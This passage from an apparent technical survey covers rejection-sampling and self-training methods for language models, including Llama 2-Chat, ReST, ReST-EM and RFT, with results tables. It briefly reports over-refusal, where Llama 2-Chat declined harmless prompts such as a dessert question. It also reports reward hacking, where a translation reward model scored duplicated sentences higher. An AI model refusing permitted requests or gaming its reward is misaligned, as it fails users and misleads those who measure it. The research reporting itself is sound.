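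From V4 onwards, the team added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds, including those used for V1 and V2. They report that this brought considerable improvements and effectively addressed the problem, but they give no figures. The fix took little extra compute because the old responses already existed, though it made the data less on-policy. If only on-policy data mattered, adding old samples should have hurt, so the result suggests that coverage of different skills matters too.

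### Evaluations by version

The team chose among candidate models at each stage using scores from the latest reward models. They had checked these scores against human annotators' quality ratings and found that higher scores generally went with higher ratings. They also scored the models with a separate reward model, trained on open datasets, to detect any divergence between reward and human preference. They found none, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

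The published comparison tested each version of Llama 2-Chat against OpenAI's ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. When scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons for both helpfulness and safety after V3. Because those reward models had also guided training, Touvron and colleagues repeated the final comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The advantage was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

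The team also validated major versions with human raters, but the published human results compare the finished models with rival systems and don't track progress from V1 to V5. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, each judged by three raters, the 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% of the time, and lost 32.5% of the time. When the team removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and agreement between raters was relatively low for this comparison.

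The evaluations show that the whole process produced a competitive chat model, but not how much rejection sampling contributed. The reward models, their training data and the prompts all changed between versions, with annotators moving from simple prompts to harder ones. After V3, the team also introduced Ghost Attention to help the model follow an instruction throughout a conversation. The sample pool changed at about the same time, so a difference between V3 and V4 could have come from either change.

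Touvron and colleagues do not report a version trained on randomly chosen candidates, which would have helped isolate the effect of selection. They also do not report a PPO-only version with the same reward models, which would have allowed a direct comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

The paper comes closest to isolating the effect of one algorithm in the last step, where PPO started from the V5 rejection-sampling checkpoint. In Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an analysis from the week of the release, Lambert describes the improvement from PPO as "a small nudge". This could mean that rejection sampling had already captured most of the available gain, or that the PPO run was too short or its settings too cautious. In either case, the step measures what PPO added after five rounds of filtering and gives little evidence of how PPO would have done from the start.

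In a more controlled experiment, the team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose substantially while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. But the model also refused more harmless requests, especially those that contained alarming words, such as a question about a dessert called Christmas Crack. This problem did not show up in the average helpfulness score, much as the loss of rhyming had not shown up in overall performance.

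### What Meta didn't publish

Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, said in a July 2024 interview (Latent Space's *Llama 2, 3 & 4*) that his team had to "reinvent the wheel". When they began, nobody had published how many annotations to collect, which algorithm to use at scale, or how often to retrain the models.

The Llama 2 paper gives the size of every weekly batch of comparisons but doesn't match the batches to the five versions of the model. It also omits the number of prompts sampled for each version, the number of winning responses used in training, and the proportion of them that came from earlier rounds. Lambert noted that the size of the reward models was also missing, and called for someone to share what happened to the data and training at each step.

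The paper doesn't give N either. The charts in its analysis extend to 100 samples, but training may have used a different number. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a typical range of 10 to 30 for Meta's next generation of models.

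## ReST and its rising thresholds, August 2023

RAFT and Llama 2-Chat needed a fresh set of samples for each new version of the model. In August 2023, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research published *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, which proposed reusing each set several times, with a stricter filter each time. They tested the idea on machine translation, which already had good automatic quality scores.

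### Grow and Improve

ReST has two nested loops. The outer loop, Grow, samples many candidates for each prompt from the current policy and adds them to the original human-written examples. A reward model scores every example once. The inner loop, Improve, then fine-tunes the policy several times on this fixed dataset, each time using only the examples that score above a threshold $\tau$. The policy from the last Improve step generates the samples for the next Grow step.

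The filter and the training loss are

$$F(x,y;\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(x,y) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D_g$ is the enlarged dataset and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a single example. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the SFT loss, an Improve step is ordinary fine-tuning on whatever passes the filter.

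Gulcehre and colleagues rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and took their thresholds from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99. A threshold of 0.0 keeps the whole dataset. Runs with fewer steps left out the lowest thresholds. They checked that the average reward in each dataset was no higher than 0.7, so every filtered set had a higher average reward than the full dataset.

Each time the threshold rises, fewer examples remain, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. Each Improve step therefore starts from the previous step's weights and uses a lower learning rate, which limits how much a small dataset can change the model.

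In the idealized theory, the intermediate thresholds would be unnecessary. The samples don't change during the inner loop, so a perfectly flexible model trained on everything above 0.99 would end up the same whether or not it had first trained on everything above 0.7. With real data, the lower thresholds let the model learn from a large set before a small one. They also let it learn from some sentences that have no candidate above 0.99.

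The guarantee from expectation-maximization covers at most the first Improve step after each Grow step, because later steps reuse samples from an older policy. Gulcehre and colleagues instead argue that a policy fitted to examples with above-average reward will itself earn above-average reward. This argument holds only if the policy fits those examples well, and it does not apply to sentences with no candidate above the threshold.

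The ReST paper describes RAFT as the special case with one Improve step per Grow step, referring to the April version of RAFT, which kept a fixed top fraction of each batch. Unlike RAFT, ReST also keeps the original examples in the mix, subject to the same filter, to stop the policy from drifting too far. Their effect may be small, because with 100 candidates per sentence, the human translations make up only about 1% of the dataset before filtering.

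### The translation experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from translation models for three datasets. These models were fairly small and produced at most 128 tokens, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about chat models.

| Dataset | Translation | Candidates per sentence | Examples after one Grow step | Improve steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 | 16 million | 5 |
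| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million | 4 |
| Internal web data | English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million | 2 |

Each Improve step ran for 500,000 gradient updates, and the team kept the checkpoint with the best reward score. The reward model, Metric X, scored each translation using only the source sentence. Metrics that compare a translation with a human reference give higher scores to similar wording even when the reference is wrong. However, a reward model without a reference is easier to exploit, and Metric X sometimes gave a translation a higher score when it contained the same sentence twice.

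Average reward on held-out sentences rose with every Improve step on all three datasets. The table gives the IWSLT results on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow and four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow and three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
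| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

(The paper gives the baseline's count as 16 million, although the baseline trained only on the original sentence pairs.)

The unfiltered run resembles the control Lambert proposes. Training on all the samples gained 1.0 point and filtering them gained another 5.9, so selection accounts for most of the improvement, although the filtered model also trained for longer. A second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on the internal data. Replacing the single threshold with a percentile for each sentence gave similar results.

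With best-of-N sampling, the best ReST model needed fewer than 10 candidates to match the reward that the supervised baseline reached with 200. After three Improve steps, best-of-200 sampling reached the maximum reward of 1, higher than the human reference translations scored.

### How fair was the comparison with PPO?

ReST beat PPO by 6.2 points with fewer samples, 16 million compared with PPO's 24 million. But ReST reused its samples heavily, and the sample counts don't include the computation for its two million updates, 500,000 in each of four Improve steps.

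The PPO run looks weak. Its reward ended only 0.7 points above the supervised baseline's, while its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues take the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking, but hacking should raise the reward being exploited. PPO's reward barely rose, so the run could simply have gone wrong.

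The PPO set-up came from earlier work on translation, and the paper reports no search over its settings. For ReST, the team chose the number of Improve steps separately for each dataset. The comparison covers only one dataset and one small model, and the human evaluation didn't include PPO. The result shows that repeatedly filtering a fixed set of samples can raise reward a lot, but it is weak evidence that ReST would beat a carefully tuned PPO.

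### Why the plain SFT loss won

The inner loop can use any loss from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards. Gulcehre and colleagues tried several, including offline actor-critic, BVMPO and GOLD. The first two train a value network, similar to PPO's critic, to predict the final reward from a partial translation. BVMPO adds a KL penalty that fades during training. GOLD is a method for learning text generation from demonstrations.

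On WMT, all of these improved on the supervised baseline after one Grow and one Improve step, but the SFT loss gave the highest reward. It also beat GOLD at every number of Improve steps. Q-learning, which estimates the eventual reward of each possible next token, did worse than ordinary supervised training. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it must make 32,000 such estimates at every position. Giving the model a desired reward as part of its input brought no notable gain either.

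Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning values when the only reward comes at the end of a sentence. Failure to fit the training data was not the cause, because their value networks reached a rank correlation above 99% on the training examples.

The paper's other explanation seems stronger. Translation is deterministic, in that adding a given token to a sentence always gives the same text and the same text always gets the same score, so a high-scoring translation didn't get its score by luck. In a game with dice, a filter would keep reckless moves that happened to succeed, and a value function could correct for this by averaging over many outcomes. Translation has no such luck to average out, so a value function has less to add.

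### What human raters preferred

Human raters saw a source sentence and two translations, one from the supervised baseline and one from a ReST model, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Gulcehre and colleagues found that every ReST variant scored significantly higher on average than the baseline, though they show the size of the gains only in a chart.

The human scores ranked the variants differently from the reward model. One Grow step gave the best human scores, even though the reward kept rising with more steps. BVMPO also did well with the raters, which Gulcehre and colleagues attribute to its value function and KL penalty. So although the SFT loss achieved the highest reward scores, it may not produce the best translations.

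The reward model was least reliable on bad translations. Among translations that people rated 3 or lower, its scores varied widely, probably because it had been trained mostly on good ones, so some poor translations can pass even a strict filter. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on newly rated samples between Grow steps, as Meta had done throughout the Llama 2-Chat project.

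### ReST for agents

Later researchers kept the alternation of sampling and filtered training but mostly dropped the rising thresholds. ReST-EM, from December 2023, filters samples by correctness, so it has no threshold to raise. *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, 2023), from the same month, applied the method to an agent that answers questions by searching for information, using ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches. A language model ranked the samples, replacing the threshold filter, and each round had a single Improve step.

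The process began with a large prompted model. After two rounds, it produced a fine-tuned model with about a hundredth of the parameters that performed comparably to the large one on difficult multi-step questions. Like the smaller Llama 2-Chat models, the fine-tuned model benefited from a larger model's output, so self-training alone can't account for its performance.

Agents often fail, and a filter discards their failed attempts. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair them instead. The agent makes three attempts at each task. A second model, the reflector, receives each failed attempt along with feedback from the environment, such as unit test results, and writes a corrected version. The agent then trains on its own successes and on the corrections that pass the filter.

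| Task | Before training | Self-training | With the reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several Wikipedia pages) | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.4% |

The reflector helped most where successes were rare. On ALFWorld, the share of successful training samples rose from 11% to 48%. The HotpotQA gain was only ten more correct answers out of 500. Still, Dou and colleagues also tried up to six ordinary attempts per HotpotQA question, to match the number of generations in three attempts and three repairs. This solved fewer training questions and produced a weaker agent. But the reflector needs reliable feedback during training, so it is of little use for open-ended conversation.

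### Avoiding lucky guesses

Luck matters more for agents than for translation, because an agent can guess the correct answer. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, modified ReST to address this. They had three copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answer questions together. One copy received the question and sent requests for help to the other two. One helper could search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts, and each could mark its answer as confident or uncertain. The group's reward was the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, minus a small penalty for each search.

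Suppose the group makes 32 attempts at a question. In 16, a helper searches, and 14 of those succeed. In the other 16, the helpers guess, and one succeeds. The correct guess earns the highest reward because it avoids the penalty for searching, so keeping only the best of the 32 attempts would teach the model to guess. Eisenstein and colleagues instead sort the attempts by their sequence of actions and pick the sequence with the highest average reward, which here includes the search. If that average exceeds 0.1, they train on the best attempt with that sequence.

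The researchers ran three rounds of training and then tested the model on its own with one search tool at a time. Before training, it searched for at least 96% of questions on every dataset, compared with between 10% and 48% afterwards. With the Wikipedia tool, its overlap score on biomedical questions rose from 0.42 to 0.54 because it relied less often on unhelpful search results. But on EntityQuestions, an unfamiliar dataset about obscure people and things, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.43, so the model had learned to search too little for those questions.

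### Filtered samples as starting points

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) uses the samples that pass the filter to set up reinforcement learning with GRPO, instead of training the model to imitate them. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, so the model learns little when all of them earn the same reward.

For each coding problem, the method samples 30 solutions and drops the problem if their rewards barely vary. If the best solution has a reward of at least 0.9 (roughly, if it passes 90% of the tests), the method cuts it off at various points, more often early than late, and adds these unfinished programs as extra prompts. GRPO then trains the model on its own new endings for these programs.

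With Qwen3-8B, the average score on coding benchmarks rose from 0.503 to 0.655 after two rounds, compared with 0.590 for ordinary GRPO and 0.526 for DPO on filtered samples. About three-fifths of the lead over GRPO came from one benchmark, APPS-500. In a shorter controlled run on that benchmark, GRPO scored 0.180, filtering the problems alone gave 0.193, using the unfinished programs alone gave 0.190, and doing both gave 0.207. The combined method used about as many GPU-hours as GRPO but sampled more than three times as many tokens. Zhoubian and colleagues didn't test SFT on the filtered solutions, so it's unclear how much of the gain the original ReST recipe would have produced.

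They also brought back the value network, which had not raised rewards in the original ReST experiments. Their network predicts which unfinished programs are likely to succeed and guides a search over them when the model answers a question, but it plays no part in training the policy. The search raised the average score to 0.689.

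## Filtering by correctness with RFT and ReST-EM, August to December 2023

ReST's rising thresholds only make sense for scores with many levels. When a checker replaces the reward model, every response scores either 0 or 1, and all thresholds below 1 keep the same responses:

$$\mathbb{1}[r(x,y)>\tau] = r(x,y) \qquad \text{for } 0\le\tau<1$$

Singh and colleagues point out that ReST's successive Improve steps would then all use identical data. Keeping only the best candidate for each prompt doesn't suit a checker either, because all correct candidates tie, and if none is correct, the rule keeps a wrong one. The usual rule is therefore to keep every correct response, so a problem can contribute anywhere from zero to N examples.

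Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already trained a model this way in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning for each question, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. STaR drew only one response per question, by taking the most probable token at each step. Questions the model got wrong supplied no training data, so it stopped improving when it stopped solving new ones. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning without the answer in the prompt. They called this step rationalization. With it, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

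RFT and ReST-EM, the two main correctness filters of late 2023, sample many responses per problem and don't use hints. A response can still reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, especially in logic tasks, where guesses often succeed. On such tasks, *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found no meaningful improvement from training on every rationale that led to a right answer.

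### RFT on grade-school mathematics

In August 2023, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced RFT, which runs a single round:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the 7,473 human-written solutions in the GSM8K training set.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training question from this model at a temperature of 0.7.
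3. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer or an arithmetic error, which a Python program detects.
4. Remove near-duplicates.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the remaining samples together.

Step 4 treats two solutions as duplicates if they have the same list of equations, even if their wording differs. RFT keeps the one whose text differs more, by edit distance, from the other solutions already selected. One question asks how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. A solution can compute 12/60 = 0.2 and then 50 × 0.2 = 10, or 50/60 = 0.8333 and then 12 × 0.8333 = 10, or do everything in one step. RFT keeps all of these. It also treats 0.2 × 50 and 50 × 0.2 as different, because Yuan and colleagues wanted the model to learn that the order doesn't matter. The count of distinct solutions therefore includes some trivial variations.

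The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test questions with one answer per question. The pooled samples contain 100 solutions from each of the four smaller models.

| Model | SFT on human solutions | RFT, own samples | RFT, pooled samples | Correct samples per question | Distinct correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 50.3% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
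| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 52.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 56.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

RFT on a model's own samples added 5 or 6 points for the four smaller models and nothing for the largest, which had 33 billion parameters. The largest model produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the human solutions, which it had trained on for three epochs before sampling. At a temperature of 1.0 it produced 4.77 distinct solutions per question, but Yuan and colleagues didn't report training on those.

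The method needed little compute for small models. Sampling from LLaMA 7B took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain it. For the 65-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues estimated 4,300 GPU-hours of sampling.

### Distinct solutions or more solutions

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the number of examples. Without step 4, the training set grew from about 47,000 examples to 400,000. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points for three of the four smaller models and rose by 1.9 points for LLaMA 7B. These differences could be due to chance, since GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions. The comparison does at least show that the seven-eighths of correct samples that step 4 removes added little.

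The benefit of the extra distinct solutions is less clear. Increasing the samples per question from 12 to 100 more than doubled the number of distinct solutions for the smaller models, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for LLaMA 7B and by 1.1 to 2.2 points for the others. New solutions to existing questions seem to help less than new questions, as Yuan and colleagues also expect.

Pooling samples from the four smaller models raised the number of distinct solutions to 12.8 per question. LLaMA 7B gained the most, but it was also learning from stronger models, and the pool contained four times as many samples. LLaMA 33B is a cleaner test because all the pooled samples came from weaker models. It improved by 1.9 points over SFT, and by 3.3 when the pool also included its own samples. Variety is a plausible reason, since the weaker models' solutions can't have been better on average than its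 own. The pool from the four smaller models didn't help LLaMA 65B or Llama 2 70B, which scored slightly below their SFT versions.

### ReST-EM

Singh's team at Google DeepMind published ReST-EM in December 2023. They wanted to find out whether self-training would still work with larger models and harder problems. They used 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 2,342 from the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming problems. The models were versions of PaLM 2, of which PaLM 2-L was the largest. Each round has four steps:

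1. Sample 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 to each APPS problem, from the current model. The temperature is 0.7, and the sampler chooses only among the 40 most probable tokens.
2. Check each MATH answer against the known one, or run each program on the problem's tests.
3. Keep the correct solutions, up to 10 per problem.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on them, stopping when performance on separate validation problems no longer improves.

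The fine-tuned model then generates the samples for the next round. In the first round, the pretrained model generates the samples, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Unlike RFT and ReST, ReST-EM doesn't mix human-written solutions into the training data.

The cap in step 3 keeps easy problems from dominating. With 32 samples, a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 yields about 29 correct solutions on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 yields 1.6. The cap cuts the ratio from about 18 to 1 to about 6 to 1. (Later methods spend more samples on difficult problems.)

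### Results for PaLM 2

On MATH, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Singh and colleagues contrast these results with RFT, whose benefit vanished as models grew. The gains at the two sizes differ by less than a point, so it is safer to say that they did not shrink with model size than that they increased.

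Harder problems may explain the contrast, because they left the larger model plenty to learn. The source of the samples may also matter. RFT sampled from models already fine-tuned on human solutions to the same questions, which left little variety in the largest model's samples. ReST-EM's first samples came from a model without that fine-tuning.

Singh and colleagues also grouped MATH problems by the pretrained model's pass rate. Accuracy improved in every group, with the largest gains on problems with pass rates between 25% and 75%. This fits the method, since the hardest problems yield few correct solutions to pass the filter and the easiest leave little room for improvement.

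The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k than the pretrained model for every k tested, though the gap was usually largest at k = 1. With a majority vote over 64 samples per MATH problem, the pretrained model scored 44.02% and the fine-tuned model 48.82%. Fine-tuning therefore did more than make the model's most common answers more frequent, since that alone would not have changed the vote.

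To check whether training had harmed other abilities, Singh and colleagues tested the models on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. They found no major loss on any task, and the model trained on MATH improved overall when prompted to reason step by step. They also graded that model's answers to the 2023 Hungarian high-school final exam in mathematics by hand. It scored higher than every other model in their comparison except GPT-4.

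### More rounds or more samples

Further rounds raised accuracy on MATH, though most of the gain came from the first round. A second round of training on APPS lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of short programming tasks.

Since three rounds use three times as many samples as one, Singh and colleagues tested whether one round with triple the data would do as well. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *Better, Faster*. They fine-tuned each of three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then ran self-training on GSM8K and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They drew 10 samples per question in each round, or 30 in the single large round. The table shows accuracy, with the Qwen2.5 results averaged over model sizes and datasets.

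| Training | PaLM 2-L on MATH | Qwen2.5 average |
|---|---|---|
| One round | shown only in a chart | 67.15% |
| One round, triple the samples | 40.3% | 67.42% |
| Two rounds | 41% | 69.02% |
| Three rounds | 41.9% | 69.73% |

For PaLM 2-L, the advantage of three rounds is 1.6 points, based on single runs. Fine-tuning is noisy enough that a model trained on 4,000 MATH questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, and repeating the runs was too expensive. The Qwen2.5 results make the advantage more credible. Tripling the samples in one round added only 0.27 points, while two more rounds added 2.58, even though the single large round used about 132,000 training examples on average and the third ordinary round used only 54,000. Later rounds add samples from a better model, which can solve some problems that the first model couldn't.

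The advantage has limits, though. On MedQA, the largest Qwen2.5 model gained nothing from the third round. Zhong and colleagues found that the smallest model, when trained with STaR's single sample per question, did worse on MedQA after the first round of self-training than before it.

### Restarting from the pretrained model

ReST continues training the model from the previous round, while ReST-EM restarts from the pretrained model each round, as STaR did to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on APPS with PaLM 2-S*, a smaller model. Both methods did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval.

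This is probably because restarting stops weight changes from accumulating. After three rounds of continued training, a model has been fine-tuned three times on the same 2,342 problems. Some of the resulting changes improve programming in general, while others only suit the style and content of APPS. A restarted model has been fine-tuned only once, on better samples than the first round had. It carries over earlier progress through its training data rather than its weights. The drawback is that skills missing from the data can disappear, as Llama 2-Chat's rhyming did.

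*Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also favours starting from a base model over continuing from an SFT checkpoint. It suggests that the base model can more freely learn ways of reasoning, without patterns left over from earlier training.

But continued training does not have to cause much forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the models' own correct responses and measured how much performance dropped on other tasks. Training only on samples from the initial model caused considerable forgetting. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially, even without a restart.

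The training settings may matter as much as the data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that SFT on another source's solutions could retain old skills well if the learning rate and batch size were small enough. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the others. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT, and found settings that caused essentially none. Restarting may therefore have helped PaLM 2-S* mainly by limiting the total change to its weights. A lower learning rate might have achieved the same, but Singh and colleagues don't report that comparison.

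### Model-written and human-written solutions

ReST-EM beat SFT on human-written solutions by a wide margin, especially for PaLM 2-L. But it trained on up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data had only one. For a fairer test, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They fine-tuned one model on the human solution to each question and another on one randomly chosen model-written solution. Training on the model-written solutions still gave better results, and using several solutions per question and more rounds improved them further.

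"Beyond Human Data", the ReST-EM paper, suggests that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2-S did better with solutions from PaLM 2-L than with its own. The larger model's data was more useful because it covered more of the training questions. Even with only one PaLM 2-L solution per question, PaLM 2-S did better than with human solutions, although the human solutions covered more questions.

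The fairer test also leaves out the roughly one-third of MATH training problems that had no correct sample. A human solution may be the only one available for these problems. The experiment shows that model-written solutions are better training data than human ones where they exist, but it doesn't show whether adding human solutions to the unsolved problems would help.

### Training accuracy and the guarantee

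Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximization, which guarantees that no round, if carried out exactly, lowers the average log-probability of success on the training problems. Accuracy on those problems rose steadily with each round, as one might expect. The guarantee does not extend to test problems, and test accuracy rose only slightly after the first round on MATH and fell in the second on APPS.

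The guarantee doesn't fully explain the rise in training accuracy either. ReST-EM only approximates the exact procedure. With a checker, the exact procedure would reach its final policy in one round, so ReST-EM's gains in later rounds must come from effects outside the idealized theory.

Overfitting is one possible source. Every round uses the same problems, and from the second round onwards the samples come from a model that has already trained on solutions to those problems. Resetting the weights only partly helps, because the new samples can include solutions the previous model memorized. The checker also accepts correct solutions that the model recalled rather than worked out. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting in the APPS result, and note that APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

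Later rounds may also add little new data. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the number of training examples averaged 44,700 in the first round, 51,000 in the second and 53,600 in the third. Once a model has solved most of the training problems it can, another round mostly adds new versions of solutions it already has.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) explains mathematically how test error can fall and then rise when a model trains repeatedly on labels it has predicted itself. Early rounds remove noise, but later ones also erode the real signal. The result doesn't carry over directly to ReST-EM, which uses a checker to remove wrong answers. In both cases, though, the number of rounds is a setting to choose by testing the model on problems it hasn't trained on.

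## How many candidates to sample and which to keep

RAFT drew 32 candidates per prompt and kept one. ReST-EM also drew 32 for each mathematics problem but kept up to ten, and ReST kept every candidate that scored above a rising threshold. These settings determine which prompts supply the training data and how varied the data are.

### Three acceptance rules on the same scores

The table adds a fixed threshold to Lambert's earlier example of five prompts with four candidates each.

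| Prompt | Scores of the four candidates | Best per prompt | Top five overall | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none | none |
| Mean score of kept candidates | | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

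The best-per-prompt rule drops no prompt, and the top-five rule drops prompt 5. The threshold also drops prompt 1 and leaves only three examples.

On these scores, a threshold of 0.65 would keep the same candidates as the top-five rule. But as the model improves, a fixed threshold becomes less selective unless engineers raise it. If another round of training raised every score by 0.2, the top-five rule would still keep five candidates, while the threshold of 0.75 would keep eight instead of three.

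Both rules also compare scores across prompts. If the reward model overrated every answer to prompt 5 by 0.3, the top-five rule would keep two answers to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1.

*WebUIProof* (2026), on models that write code for web interfaces, combines two of the rules by keeping the best candidate per prompt only if it reaches a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.65, this would keep one answer to each of prompts 1 to 4 and drop prompt 5. Because scoring a candidate requires running its code, a quick check first throws out code that is obviously malformed or cut off.

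*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) tested whether rejecting bad candidates or ranking candidates helped more in a model that reasons about a user's history before making a recommendation. It sampled five pieces of reasoning per history and scored each by its usefulness for the prediction. A fixed cut-off at zero rejected few cases and barely helped. Most of the gain came from ranking the candidates for the same history, and datasets whose candidates had similar scores gained less. A stricter cut-off might have helped more, so the result is mainly evidence against thresholds that nearly every candidate passes.

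### The number of candidates and the temperature

With a reward model and the best-per-prompt rule, a larger N always raises the expected score of the winner, but by less and less. Dong and colleagues give a bound for rewards that lie within a range of width $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le N} r(x,y_i)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log N}$$

The bound is very loose. At N = 8 its last term already exceeds $B$, which is more than any selection could gain. The gain grows more like the square root of $\log N$. With normally distributed rewards, going from 8 candidates to 32 raises the best candidate's expected reward only from 1.42 to 2.07 standard deviations above the mean.

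RAFT's experiments varied N and the sampling temperature on the dialogue data. Distinct-2, in the last column, is the number of different two-word sequences in the test responses divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| N | Temperature | Mean reward of best candidates before training | Mean reward after training | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | – | – | 0.772 | 0.250 |
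| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 0.237 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 0.263 |
| 16 | 0.85 | not given | 2.251 | 0.239 |
| 32 | 0.85 | not given | 2.329 | 0.245 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 0.258 |

At a temperature of 0.85, going from 8 candidates to 32 made the gain over the SFT model about 11% larger. Training time grew by much less than the fourfold increase in candidates. In runs at a temperature of 1.0, it rose from about 5 hours to 7, and training levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds with 32 candidates, compared with 15 to 18 with 8. People who compared the two models on 100 prompts preferred the 32-candidate model on 40 and the 8-candidate model on 24, with 36 ties.

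Temperature had little effect on the final reward. Before training, the best of eight candidates scored 0.93 lower at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.7, but after training the gap was only 0.055. Dong and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature may help the model generalize, since at 0.7 the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

The higher temperature also gave more varied responses. Some of the difference in distinct-2 comes from length, because longer texts repeat more word pairs and the responses after training at 0.7 were about 10% longer. But the average share of distinct words within 100-word segments, which doesn't depend on response length in this way, also rose from 0.581 to 0.605.

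Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger N to make up for the lost reward. In the table, the model had both a higher reward and more varied output with 32 candidates at temperature 1.0 than with 8 candidates at 0.7. At much higher temperatures, the SFT model may begin to produce random symbols.

### Why a checker favours easy prompts

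A checker may reject every candidate for a prompt. The table applies the pass@k formula, $1-(1-p)^N$, to three pass rates.

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one correct answer, N = 32 | Expected correct answers, N = 32 | Average draws needed for 40 correct answers |
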